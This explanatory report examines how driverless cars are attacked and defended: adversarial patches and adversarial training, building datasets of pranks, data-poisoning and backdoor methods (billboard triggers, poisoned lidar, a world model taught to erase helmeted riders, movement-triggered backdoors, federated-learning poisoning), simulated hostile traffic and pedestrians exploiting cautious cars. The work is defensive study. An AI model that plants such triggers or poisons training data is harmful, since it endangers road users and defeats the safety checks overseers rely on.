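| Study and defence | Attacks unlike those in training? | Did the attacker know the defence? | Detections or driving? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik: training on worst-case rectangles | Partly: other shapes, but still small visible patches | Yes | Labels on digital images |
| Chen and colleagues: training on one attack | Yes | No | Detections and distance estimates |
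| Chen and colleagues: training on four attacks | No | No | Detections and distance estimates |
| Lee and colleagues: training on 50 fixed patches | Partly: new patches from the same method | Yes, for the new patches | Detections |
| Wu, Guo and colleagues: training on patched stop signs | Yes: other objects and see-through patterns | No | Detections, including outdoors |
| Wu, Guo and colleagues: AdROD | Yes: no attacks in training | Yes in some image tests, except for its random numbers | Detections and simulated driving |
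| Lyu and colleagues: training on one camouflage | No: same pattern, new camera settings | No | Detections and vehicle areas in simulation |
| *Adversarial Wear and Tear*: training on simulated damage | Yes: real damage, but no malicious patches | No attacker | Labels on images |

These experiments support using adversarial training against attacks a company already knows about. Retraining on examples of a patch can make that patch much less effective, often with little loss of accuracy on clean images. This would be valuable if most attackers copied a pattern they found online.

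The evidence for protection against new attacks is weaker. Gains sometimes carried over to a different attack or object, but they were usually smaller, and in a few cases training made the model worse. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik report the most favourable result against an attacker who knows the model. They made new attacks throughout training but tested only classifiers on digital images. A much better test of whether adversarial training can protect a car from new patches would be to train a modern detector this way, make new patches against the finished model, and check whether a car using it stops in time.

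## What would a training set of malicious acts have to contain?

A training set of malicious acts would have to contain many different tricks and far more innocent scenes that look like them. It would also need the correct response to each scene, which is the hardest part to get because it can depend on something the car's cameras didn't record, such as who put a cone in the road before the car arrived.

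### Fleet recordings

Fleet recordings provide real sensor data on what people do to driverless cars on the street, but nearly all of the footage is uneventful. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for unusual situations. Automated rules and a language model that can interpret images picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of that, or roughly 2,000 miles, which is 0.03% of the original.

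Waymo has published 4,021 clips from searches of this kind. They fall into 11 categories, including construction zones, debris and vehicles cutting in. No category is for deliberate interference, although the construction scenes could include a prank with cones.

Such searches may also miss the most successful tricks, because their rules rely on labels that software has already given to the objects in a recording. If that software also failed to recognize an altered stop sign, the log would show only a car driving through a junction with no stop sign. Cases where someone has put cones around a car are much easier to find, since the car stands still and may signal a remote agent for help. A training set built only from fleet recordings would therefore probably contain too many blocked cars and too few missed signs. Comparing the logs with the stored map would recover some of the missing cases.

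### How many cases would a fleet record?

Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, according to the company's September count (Waymo, 2026). They add more than 4 million miles a week, according to its safety data from June.

Suppose one type of prank happens once every 10 million miles. The whole record would hold about 27 cases, and the fleet would add about 21 a year. The 6.4 million miles that Xu and colleagues describe would have a 53% chance of containing none.

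Those 27 cases would also have to cover a wide variety of scenes. If the prank could happen on five kinds of street, in four kinds of lighting, with five props and three ways for the prankster to behave, there would be 5 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 300 combinations. The 27 cases could cover at most 9% of them. If every combination were equally likely, the company would need an average of about 1,900 cases to see each one at least once, because many would repeat. At 21 cases a year, that would take around 90 years.

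The situation is actually better than this, because a model doesn't have to see every combination. It can learn what cones look like at night from ordinary roadworks, and a growing fleet would collect cases faster.

But the company also has to keep some cases for testing. If it sets aside seven of the 27, even a perfect score on those seven would be weak evidence that the car can handle the prank, because a car that fails 35% of the time would still get all seven right about one time in 20 (0.65^7 ≈ 0.05).

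Real pranks also cluster, so counting incidents can make a training set look more varied than it is. The Denver man alone accounts for about 30 incidents, slightly more than the hypothetical total, but he used much the same method in all of them.

### Staged acts and paid testers

A company can spend an afternoon staging an event that its fleet might meet only once a year. Waymo does this at Castle, a 113-acre test site on a former air force base in California. According to Waymo (2020), its library held over 40,000 staged scenarios, not counting variations. Some had never come up on public roads, and others happen once in hundreds of millions of miles. In one scenario, a person walks out of a portable toilet into the street.

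Consumer Reports toured the site before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public. Employees nicknamed "fauxes" jaywalked, cycled and drove erratically around the test cars. Four of them played careless movers and spilled boxes in front of a car, then did it twice more with slightly different timing. The head of the testing team wouldn't say how many times Waymo repeats such a test.

Engineers can then make many versions of each staged scene by recording it, rebuilding it in simulation and changing the positions or speeds of the people and vehicles, as Waymo (2022) explains. When an act is too dangerous to stage with a person, they use a mannequin or a fully synthetic scene.

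Staging is especially useful here because the company knows who placed the cone and why. Its weakness is that staged scenes tend to resemble one another. Waabi, another self-driving developer, points out that a closed track has few vehicles and props compared with real traffic. Waabi is promoting its own alternative, but other accounts support the point. Digital Trends found no buildings in Castle's testing area, only roads, driveways and intersections. A model trained on pranks filmed there might learn to associate pranks with empty surroundings, or with the same few employees.

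The published accounts of Castle describe staff acting out planned scenes. They don't mention anyone whose job is to keep inventing tricks until one fools the car. Such testers would be closer to an adaptive attacker. They would also record their failures, which people who post prank videos rarely do, so the company could estimate how often each trick works. If testers tried a trick 300 times without success, the company could be about 95% confident that the trick works less than 1% of the time in those conditions, because 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05.

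### Generated scenes

Waymo also generates scenes by computer with the Waymo World Model (Waymo, 2026), which adapts Google DeepMind's scene generator, Genie 3, to produce matching camera and lidar data. Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange the road and the people on it, or change how the Waymo car drives. The published examples include a tornado, an elephant, a reckless driver leaving the road and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex. None includes a fake sign or a prank, though the controls look well suited to making them.

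The World Model can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with several sensors. In principle, a company could convert a bystander's video of a prank into a training scene. But the bystander had no lidar, so the model has to generate the lidar data. That may be good enough for simulating a man carrying cones, but it would be a poor way to learn what a laser attack does to a sensor.

A generated scene of an altered sign can look right to a person but be wrong in details that matter to a recognition model. Yuan and Zhang warn in *AdvScene* (2026) that small changes in a patch's colour or edges can alter the model's output. Real photographs avoid this problem, but each one captures a single distance, angle and lighting condition, and repeating them on a road is laborious and often unsafe.

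Yuan and Zhang photographed real places from many angles, reconstructed them in 3D and attached an adversarial patch to a surface there. They checked seven scenes against photographs of printed patches. The reconstructions matched the photographs on attack success 99.30% of the time, compared with 93.54% for the usual shortcut of pasting a patch onto a flat image.

The shortcut did worst in close views from the side, where it sometimes predicted that a patch would usually work when the printed patch almost never did. A company that trained on such images would spend effort on attacks that fail in reality. The 3D method is designed for fixed, printed patches in mostly still scenes, so it wouldn't help with a person who walks up to a car and puts a cone on it.

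NVIDIA has already released 40,000 generated driving clips. It acknowledges that reconstructed scenes can have gaps when shown from a new viewpoint. Its software fills these gaps with plausible detail, which may be fine for a hedge but could ruin an adversarial patch whose effect depends on exact colours.

More footage doesn't guarantee a better car either. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, by researchers at the American standards agency NIST, warns that training on synthetic data can worsen performance on real roads. A company could sensibly check this by adding generated pranks to the training data and testing whether the car gets better at handling real ones it hasn't trained on. But with only a handful of real cases to test on, the company may struggle to tell whether the training helped.

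### Labelling a cone

A recording of a cone in the road shows the cone's colour, size and position, but usually not whether a road crew or a prankster put it there. Whoever labels the scene therefore needs outside facts, such as a permit, later video or a police report.

Datasets of genuine roadworks show the limits of ordinary labels. *ROADWork* (2024) collected work zones from 18 American cities and found that no two were truly alike, and that recognising the objects wasn't enough to drive through them. According to *WorkDrive* (2026), the dataset's 4,375 videos include details of the lanes, the type of work and the path to drive, but not the reasons for taking that path. *WorkDrive* adds labels that link causes to decisions. Such a label might record that cones close the right-hand lane, so the car should move left. If a prankster placed the cones, that reasoning would be mistaken even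 though every object was identified correctly.

If annotators labelled every cone layout without a matching permit as a prank, most of those labels could be wrong. Suppose that cars meet 100,000 genuine layouts for every fake one, and that 1% of the genuine ones have no matching permit because of emergency repairs or clerical errors. There would then be 1,000 genuine layouts without a permit for each fake one, so about 99.9% of the prank labels would be wrong.

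Later video is often better evidence because it may show a crew starting work or a man laughing as he drives away. Even good footage can leave questions open. Denver police identified the Corolla, but Stumpf reports that it was registered to a company that leases vehicles to ride-hailing drivers.

A training set should label authority, intent and legality separately, because the car mostly has to recognize authority. It doesn't need to settle whether the Denver man committed a crime. The Atlanta residents who put out a toy road sign had no authority, but they meant no harm. When nobody can establish who placed something, the label should be "unknown", because forcing a choice would only add errors.

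Outside facts are also a problem because the car won't have them when it has to act. If two scenes look identical and differ only in whether there is a permit, training cannot teach a model to tell them apart from the images. The model can at best learn how often such scenes are genuine, and it may instead pick up an irrelevant clue, such as the presence of a Toyota Corolla. The record should therefore separate what the car could have known at the time from what investigators found out later.

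A useful record would have at least four parts:

| Part of the record | What to include | Example: a man traps a car with cones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The event | Sensor data from before the trick began, the software version and what the software detected | The man blocks the road, gets out and places the cones |
| Evidence of authority | What the car could detect, and separately what people learned afterwards | No work vehicle in view; the city later confirms that it issued no permit |
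| The safest response | Expert ratings of several possible actions at several moments | Stay still while he is close; ask a remote agent for help; leave slowly if there is a clear path |
| The outcome | Injuries, delay and damage, including cases where the trick failed | No injuries, a long delay and a cleaning bill |

Each example needs a separate entry for the safest response, because the car in the recording may have handled the event badly. Xu and colleagues asked experts to rate three possible paths from 0 to 10 at chosen moments, and ensured that at least one path scored above 6. Several responses to the same scene can therefore be rated acceptable. But each path covers only five seconds, and a car surrounded by cones may have to decide what to do over half an hour.

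The outcome doesn't show which response was safest either. A car that ignores a fake stop sign may come to no harm because there is no traffic, but the same choice at a genuine sign could kill someone. Simulation can help by replaying the event with a different decision, as Waymo does to check whether its car could safely have driven on instead of yielding.

### Why the data age

Pranksters may change their tactics in response to a software update, so footage of their tricks can go out of date, while footage of weather stays useful for years. If a company trains its cars to ignore a cone on the bonnet, someone who wants to stop one will try something else. Videos then spread whatever works, as happened with San Francisco's "Week of Cone", so a trick can go from rare to common faster than a company can collect examples of it.

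Suppose half of the recorded cases stop resembling current tricks every six months. A fleet that collects 21 cases a year would never have more than about 15 current ones, however long it kept recording, because old cases would eventually go out of date as fast as new ones arrived. Collecting cases faster would raise that limit.

Printed patches are an extreme case, because an attacker with access to the retrained model can design new ones to fool it, as Lee and colleagues did.

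The cars change too. By 2020, Waymo had changed its vehicles and sensors five times in about a decade. An old recording may show a prank from a camera position that no current car has, so engineers might have to convert the recording or stage the prank again.

Old cases are still worth keeping, because people may return to a trick they remember and a new software version can undo an earlier fix. But a company that tests on a random share of its cases will overestimate how well its cars handle new tricks. It should train on all cases up to a certain date and test on later ones.

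### Teaching a fleet bad lessons

Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) represents the poisoned set as D′ = D ∪ Δ, where D is the original data and Δ is the data the attacker adds or changes. The attacker keeps Δ small, and D′ statistically close to D, to get past the company's checks.

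Training data is easier to manipulate when the event is rare. If a company has 27 examples of a prank and one group stages 30 more, that group supplies more than half of the examples. The group could surround cars with cones on clear roads, week after week, until the company trains its cars to edge past them. Every label would be correct, because the staged roads really were clear, but the cars might then edge past the cones around a real excavation.

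Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) tested a different way to poison training data through the surroundings in *Bait and Switch*. They trained a network to recognise traffic-light colours in one simulated town, where its accuracy was 99.57%. Its accuracy fell to 65.51% in a second town, so they retrained it there. During retraining, billboards beside the lights showed one of three animals, each matched to a colour. The attacker never touched the dataset, and an honest person labelled every light.

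After the retraining, the attacker swapped the animals. A network trained without this trick scored 98.25% in the second town. With poisoned billboards at three of the 37 traffic lights, accuracy fell to 77%, and with billboards at all 37 it fell to 33.89%, about the same as guessing among three colours. The network had learned to rely partly on the animals. It also made more mistakes when the billboards stood beside different lights. After training with three billboards, its accuracy in that test fell to 85%.

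The experiment ran entirely in a simulator, and the retraining used data from a single town. A company that retrains on data from many cities would dilute the attacker's contribution, perhaps to almost nothing. It could also blank out the billboards in its recordings and check whether the network's outputs change. The result still matters because it shows that a network can learn the wrong thing from correctly labeled data.

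Some other poisoning attacks, unlike the billboards, require the attacker to alter the training data itself. *Mirage* (2026) poisons lidar recordings but leaves every label correct, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack. *BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a driving world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop. Its poisoned samples teach the model to erase delivery riders in yellow helmets from its predictions.

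The researchers poisoned 2.5% or 5% of the data used for further training, and ordinary prediction accuracy stayed about the same. The resulting fault affected the final driving decision 86.2% of the time with the intended rider, but only 24.6% of the time with a similar rider in blue. A company that uses a world model to generate training scenes has reason to worry, because a generator with such a fault could leave the same hazard out of thousands of scenes.

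The trigger can also be a pattern of movement. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) trained a simulated car to turn left suddenly when two vehicles passed it at the same time, by poisoning 10% to 40% of the training data. Poisoning more of the data made the trigger more reliable but made normal driving worse, which would help a company notice the attack.

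That trade-off gives some protection. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) argues that a model that performs plainly worse is unlikely to reach production, but a hidden fault that appears only with its trigger is harder to catch. Companies can clean the data before training and look for hidden faults afterwards. A simple precaution against staged events would be to limit how much of the training set comes from any one person, place or week.

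### Limits on collecting and sharing

The most realistic way to collect data on fake signs would be to plant them on public roads, but that would endanger people who never agreed to take part. A human driver might brake hard for a fake stop sign, or pull out believing that other traffic has to stop. The company would presumably also need the road authority's permission. A closed track avoids the danger, as does a public road closed for the test, which would also provide real surroundings.

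Recording bystanders is harder to avoid, since a driverless car films everyone it passes. In a collection of malicious acts, the labels can also amount to accusations. The Denver man had not been charged by early December, so labeling a clip that shows his face "malicious" would accuse him of something no court had tested. The label "no authority found" would be fairer and more useful to the car. Blurring faces would protect privacy, but it could remove clues to whether a pedestrian is about to step out.

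Sharing recordings between firms would add places and tricks that no single fleet has encountered. It would also reveal where each firm drives and what its cars get wrong. Even in its public dataset, Waymo withheld the names of the cities as confidential. A file of tricks that worked, with the software versions, would help attackers if it leaked. Firms could reduce that risk by sharing the scene and the safest response but not how their own cars reacted.

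Firms can also cooperate through federated learning, in which each firm trains on its own recordings and shares only the resulting changes to a common model. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Garg, Jönsson and colleagues, 2024) showed that a dishonest participant could exploit this arrangement. The researchers tested two attacks on a model that predicts where vehicles will go. One made the shared model worse while its updates looked harmless, and the other planted a hidden fault that common defences failed to stop.

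Because the recordings stay private, the other firms can't inspect the data behind a suspicious update. Staged scenes may be easier to share than fleet footage or model updates, because the people filmed can consent and the firm that staged the scene knows who placed every cone.

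## Can a car be trained to cope with hostile drivers and pedestrians?

A car can be trained to cope with hostile drivers and pedestrians to some extent. In simulated tests, training against aggressive drivers cut crashes by a tenth to just over a third. People who only want the car to stop know that it should usually stop for a person in the road, so training helps less against them.

A car can detect a hostile driver or pedestrian and still respond badly, for example by letting several vehicles box it in. Training therefore has to change the driving policy, the part of the software that chooses steering and speed.

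### Training against a simulated attacker

Adversarial scenario training applies the min-max idea from image recognition to traffic. The attacker changes how another road user moves instead of changing pixels:

max over π of min over f in F of J(π, f)

Here π is the driving policy, f is the behaviour of the surrounding traffic, and F is the set of behaviours the attacker can choose from. J is the policy's total reward, which rises as the car gets closer to its destination and falls if it hits something. The attacker looks for the traffic behaviour that gives the lowest reward, and training then adjusts the policy to raise that reward.

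Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, short for closed-loop adversarial training, built a practical version in a driving simulator. They took 500 nine-second scenes from Waymo's public recordings, 400 for training and 100 for testing. One other vehicle in each scene acts as the attacker. A round of training has five steps:

1. The program picks a scene and keeps its first second as recorded.
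2. A traffic-forecasting model proposes 32 paths the attacking vehicle could take over the next eight seconds, and estimates how likely a normal driver would be to take each one.
3. The program compares each path with the policy's last five drives through the scene and checks for collisions.
4. It chooses the path with the highest score, which is roughly the path's likelihood multiplied by the chance of a collision.
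5. The policy drives the scene against that path and learns from the result. The program saves the new drive for the next attack on that scene.

As the policy learns to avoid one attack, the program searches for another that exploits the policy's new behavior. This is practical because each attack takes about three seconds to generate, compared with about two and a half minutes for an earlier method, STRIVE.

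Zhang and colleagues compared this loop with three simpler kinds of training:

| Training | Crash rate in recorded traffic | Crash rate under attack | Route completed in recorded traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded traffic only | 19.89% | 43.33% | 72.91% |
| Attacks from hand-written rules | 15.61% | 30.31% | 62.42% |
| Attacks prepared before training | 17.15% | 36.96% | 68.89% |
| CAT, with new attacks throughout | 13.43% | 28.15% | 72.47% |

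CAT reduced crashes by about a third in both kinds of traffic, and the car completed as much of its route in recorded traffic as before. Training on attacks prepared in advance helped much less, which fits Lee and colleagues' finding that a detector trained on old patches remained vulnerable to new ones. The test was fairly demanding because Zhang and colleagues generated new attacks against each finished policy. However, they used the same attack method in training and testing, so the result doesn't show how the policy would handle a different kind of attacker.

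Even the best policy drove badly, crashing in more than one in eight ordinary nine-second scenes. The comparison between methods is therefore more informative than the crash rates.

The benefit may also be smaller than a third. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) reran CAT as a baseline for their own method, with the same simulator and learning algorithm and 480 recorded scenes. CAT reduced the crash rate from 18.65% to 15.95% in normal traffic, a relative reduction of 14%, and from 40.31% to 35.77% under attack, a relative reduction of 11%. Researchers have little incentive to get the best out of a rival method, but the gap between these results and the original ones is large enough to make the original figures uncertain.

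Another weakness is that the attacking vehicle's path is fixed before the scene begins. If the car slows down, the attacker doesn't slow down to block it. A person trying to box in a car would keep adjusting, so CAT trains the car more to avoid a dangerous manoeuvre than to deal with a persistent opponent.

### Crashes that nobody could avoid

An attacker with no restrictions can always cause a crash, for example by swerving into the side of the car from the next lane. If the car gets the same penalty whatever it does, it can't learn which responses are better. It may instead learn to drive less, because that reduces its penalties. Zhang and colleagues saw something like this when training with their hand-written attacks, which reduced crashes but also cut the share of the route completed by about ten percentage points.

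The results of such training depend partly on how researchers score a crash. Zhang and colleagues' reward records only whether the car hit something, so a collision at 5 mph gets the same penalty as one at 30 mph. But braking is worthwhile even when it can't prevent a crash. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked hard but still hit a nine-year-old who had darted into the road near a school, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious* (2026). The child wasn't seriously hurt. If the penalty rose with impact speed, a policy could learn from crashes like this to brake even when it can't avoid a collision.

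Whether a crash is avoidable also depends on when the scene starts. At 17 mph, a car needs about four metres to stop even if it brakes instantly at 7 metres per second squared, so it can't avoid hitting a child who appears three metres ahead. If the car had slowed to 8 mph as it approached a school, it would need only about one metre. A training program that discards every scene with no escape in the last second would discard this one, and the car couldn't learn from it to slow down near schools.

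Researchers limit the attacker in several ways. CAT favours paths a normal driver might take and allows only one attacking vehicle. Other methods restrict the attacker to movements a real vehicle could make, or penalise it for breaking traffic rules. Mei and colleagues point out that a manoeuvre can be plausible for the attacker and still leave the car no way to avoid a crash.

They therefore require that at least one possible policy could get through the scene safely. Nobody can check every possible policy, so they used a rule-based expert driver to judge which attacks could be avoided, then trained the attack generator to prefer those. The number of unsolvable scenes fell from 606 to 20, out of roughly 15,000. In the remaining attacks, the vehicles still came just as close to colliding, within about 0.58 seconds on average.

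Removing the unsolvable scenes made little difference to the crash rate in normal traffic. It fell from 15.95% to 14.79%, which is less than the variation between training runs. Only 4% of the original scenes were unsolvable, so there wasn't much to remove. Predicting which scenes the current policy would fail and practising those more often helped more, bringing the crash rate down to 11.80%. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) takes this idea further by optimising the whole mix of training scenes.

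The expert driver also has an unfair advantage because it has exact information about where every other vehicle will go next. It can survive some scenes that a car that has to predict those movements could not.

### What the restrictions leave out

Restricting the attacker to plausible driving can exclude the behaviour that a malicious person would choose. Suppose the forecasting model gives an ordinary cut-in a probability of 20%, and the cut-in would cause a crash in one of the car's last five drives. A deliberate swerve has a probability of 2% but would cause a crash in all five. If the five drives count equally, the cut-in scores 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.04 and the swerve scores 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. CAT would select the cut-in, even though the swerve, if attempted, is five times as likely to cause a crash.

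This is sensible for training a car to handle bad drivers, who are much more common than malicious ones. But the forecasting model was trained on ordinary traffic, in which hardly anyone tries to hit another car, so it will assign malicious behavior a low probability even if driverless taxis encounter it often.

A larger problem is that the attacker in these experiments is rewarded for collisions, while the people who interfere with driverless cars usually want them to stop. The Denver man, for example, trapped cars without hitting them. The attacker gets no reward for parking across the road and waiting, and a nine-second scene is too short to show what happens after a car is blocked. CAT also leaves out hostile pedestrians and cyclists, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

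Researchers could instead reward the simulated attacker for the time the car spends trapped, and run each scene for several minutes. The car could then learn to leave itself room to turn, to avoid stopping close behind a vehicle that has blocked it before, and to call for help early. It would still need a strict penalty for moving towards people, or it might learn to escape by pushing through them.

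### Varied traffic without an attacker

In self-play, software trains against copies of itself, so it can encounter difficult traffic without anyone designing an attacker. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of training in a simulator called Gigaflow. A single network controls every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 in each simulated world. Each one has its own random priorities, such as the weight it gives to avoiding collisions, obeying red lights and staying in lane, and the others can't see them. As a result, some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a rare few will drive against traffic.

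A full Gigaflow training run covers 1.6 billion km in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. It costs under $8,000, or less than $5 per million km. Gigaflow used no recordings of human driving, but its policy beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks.

The trained policy drove an average of 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents in simulation. The researchers set every road user in this test to put safety first, so the result shows how well careful drivers interact with one another but is little evidence of how the policy would cope with hostile road users.

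The benchmark crashes are more informative because other software controlled the traffic. In 44,097 scenes based on Waymo recordings, the policy had 187 collisions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. More than half of the 187 involved other vehicles doing things such as swerving straight into the car. On another benchmark, a fifth of the recorded infractions came from pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road and didn't react to the car's attempt to avoid them.

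The researchers attribute most of these crashes to flaws in the benchmarks. That is fair if the aim is to measure ordinary driving, and many of the crashes may have been unavoidable. But a hostile driver could also swerve into the car, and a hostile pedestrian could keep walking. A test of how the car copes with hostile people would have to count these cases and measure how hard the car hit.

Gigaflow produces reckless road users but probably not malicious ones. Some are penalized only lightly for collisions, but none is rewarded for causing one or for trapping another car. The policy may even learn to rely on other road users to brake, since they often will if crashing is penalized. That would be dangerous around someone who wants a confrontation.

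*TerraZero* (2026) describes self-play as an automatic curriculum, because the surrounding traffic improves along with the policy. However, the traffic becomes more competent, not necessarily more hostile. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained by self-play can drift away from human behaviour and fail to coordinate safely with people.

Newer work addresses some of the other gaps. Gigaflow moves pedestrians with the same steering model as cars, so it simulates someone jumping off a kerb poorly. *SHRED* (2026) gives pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles their own goals and ways of moving. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains on simulated camera views instead of exact positions.

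The original result may also be hard to repeat. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to adapt the approach for eventual use in Tartu, Estonia. The resulting policies didn't match Gigaflow's performance, though the researchers changed the training in several ways. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues themselves say that nobody can make claims about the physical world until someone transfers such a policy to real cars.

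### The crossing game

Even a car that drives perfectly can give people a reason to step in front of it. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analysed crossing the road as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians usually give way to human drivers because they have more to lose and can't be sure the driver is sober and paying attention. A driverless car is never drunk or distracted, so pedestrians can be much more confident that it will stop.

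A simple calculation shows how strong the incentive is. Suppose that crossing at once is worth 1 to a pedestrian, waiting is worth 0 and being hit is worth −1,000. If p is the chance that the car fails to yield, stepping out is worth on average:

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1,000) = 1 − 1,001p

The pedestrian gains by stepping out whenever p, the chance that the car fails to stop, is below 1 in 1,001. If one human driver in 100 would fail to stop, stepping out is worth about −9, so waiting is much better. If the car always yields, stepping out is worth 1, and the pedestrian gains by doing it every time.

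Training the car to be safer can't remove this incentive, because a safer car makes stepping out more attractive. In this simple game, a policy deters people only if the car sometimes doesn't yield. It would have to fail to yield at least once in every 1,001 attempts, and at that minimum rate the cars would hit about ten of every 10,000 people who stepped out anyway, which no company could defend.

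Legal liability also pushes companies to build cars that yield. According to the Maclean's article *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, Volvo and Google had promised to accept liability for collisions involving their cars, and such promises are likely to lead to cars that avoid all contact with pedestrians and cyclists.

A car could bluff by approaching as if it wouldn't stop and then braking late. But people would eventually notice that it always stops, and late braking leaves less room for error.

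Someone who wants to trap the car is even harder to deter. If trapping it is worth 20 to them instead of 1, they gain by stepping out whenever p is below 20 in 1,020, or 1 in 51. An angry pedestrian might therefore step out despite a risk of collision that would deter an impatient one.

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Millard-Ball's summary of his argument, suggests that self-driving cars might cut in front of one another because each can count on the other to brake. A human driver could also cut in front of a self-driving car, at less personal risk than a pedestrian who steps in front of one.

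The argument depends on people being able to recognise a driverless car, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out. If they couldn't, and one human driver in 100 would fail to stop, driverless cars would have to make up about 90% of traffic before stepping out at random became worthwhile. But the sensors on the roofs of Waymo's cars make them easy to recognise, so people can single them out while they are still rare. According to Waymo (2024), a roof display also shows pedestrians when the car is yielding. This reassures people who have a right to cross, but people who want to take advantage of the car can see it too.

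### Do people exploit cautious cars?

SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* report, describes hostile people taking advantage of software that stops the car from moving when someone is too close. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo car for six minutes with Doug Fulop and two other passengers inside. Waymo's support staff told them to stay in the car and didn't drive it away remotely. The car left only when the man got distracted and stepped far enough away. In Los Angeles, five people on e-bikes surrounded another Waymo car and tried to open its doors.

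These cases fit the crossing game, but they don't show that ordinary pedestrians have learned to exploit the cars. If one in 1,000 of Waymo's roughly 400,000 weekly rides involved an attack like the one on Fulop, there would be about 400 a week, and the news would probably have reported far more of them. But news reports would miss a pedestrian who steps out two seconds early because the approaching car is a Waymo.

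Millard-Ball's prediction was about cities where driverless cars are the norm, which he imagined for 2050, so evidence from a few thousand driverless cars among human drivers can't refute it. A better test would be to film the same crossings over several months and compare how often people step out in front of driverless and human-driven cars at similar distances and speeds. If his argument is right, the difference should grow as people get used to driverless cars.

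The cars don't always yield, either. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes how *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars failing to stop for him at a marked crossing near his home. A year later, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reported that the once-deferential cars had become more assertive and less patient with pedestrians.

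This assertiveness does not solve the problem, because a car that does not give way just to be polite can still brake for someone in its path. Assertive driving may discourage people who hesitate at the kerb, but it does little about someone already standing in front of the bumper, as Fulop's attacker was. It can also take priority away from people who have a right to cross.

Stepping out in front of a car is never completely safe, as the Santa Monica crash showed, but the risk depends mostly on distance. A person who steps out 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 mph gives it plenty of room to stop, while one who steps out five metres ahead will probably be hit. The car's braking limits therefore deter people from last-second stunts, but not from walking into the road early and staying there.

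There is less evidence about drivers. In interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), passengers in China called driverless taxis overly cautious, and one said that drivers in Wuhan don't necessarily yield. Those drivers may behave the same way around all cars, so the remark doesn't show that they treat driverless taxis worse.

### Can norms, cameras and fines deter people?

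The simple crossing game includes only one deterrent for pedestrians, the risk of being hit. Most people also don't want to hold up strangers or look foolish, and this can deter them even when the car is certain to stop. If crossing at once has a payoff of 1 for a pedestrian and the embarrassment has a payoff of −2, they will wait. This reluctance may best explain why cautious cars still get around.

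Norms differ between places, however. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes a street in Rome where residents walk calmly through traffic that makes tourists hesitate. Stepping in front of driverless cars could become a local custom too, if enough people see others do it without consequences. Norms are also weakest against people who want to annoy the company or its passengers, because they intend to cause disruption.

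Cameras help only if someone acts on the footage. A passenger in the Los Angeles incident said he felt safer than he would have with a human driver, partly because the car was recording everything. In Denver, the police had video of the man with the cones, but prosecutors at first declined to charge him.

Fines work the same way as embarrassment in the calculation. If a fine is worth −50 to a pedestrian who gains 1 by stepping out, the authorities would have to fine more than one offender in 50 to deter them. To deter someone who gains 20 by trapping the car, the authorities would have to fine more than two in five. Driverless cars could supply the evidence, but Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* argues that no Western city would take the political risk of punishing people this way. Virginia, Denver, California and New York City have decriminalised jaywalking since 2020.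 Those reforms don't necessarily protect someone who deliberately traps a passenger, so a narrower law against obstruction might be easier to pass.

Millard-Ball suggests that cities could put up fences and enforce jaywalking laws more strictly, or give busy streets over to pedestrians and make cars drop passengers off at the edge. Fences would deter people from stepping into the road without the car having to threaten them, but they would inconvenience pedestrians who aren't trying to exploit the cars.

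Researchers are also looking for ways to stop cautious cars getting stuck. Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, modelled an encounter between a car and a pedestrian as a series of moves instead of a single choice, so each can respond to the other as they get closer. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, add proxemics, the study of personal space. People tend to feel uncomfortable when a car creeps towards them, so the car could impose a small penalty without a collision. But creeping towards a person is hard to justify if they have fallen or are confused, and it could provoke an attacker.

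Training may help more by reducing what people gain from blocking the car. If a car detects within seconds that someone is deliberately blocking it, backs up where the road behind is clear and takes another street, that person delays it briefly instead of trapping it for six minutes. That could discourage people without putting them in danger. It wouldn't work when attackers surround the car, because the car may then have no safe direction to move in.

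## Can a car tell a genuine instruction from an illegitimate one?

A car often can't tell from its own sensors, because a prankster can use the same cones as a road crew. The crew's cones are binding because a road authority approved them, and that approval usually isn't visible from the street. But fakes are rare and driving into a real closure can kill a worker, so a car should nearly always obey cones, even when they seem suspicious.

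### Authority and appearance

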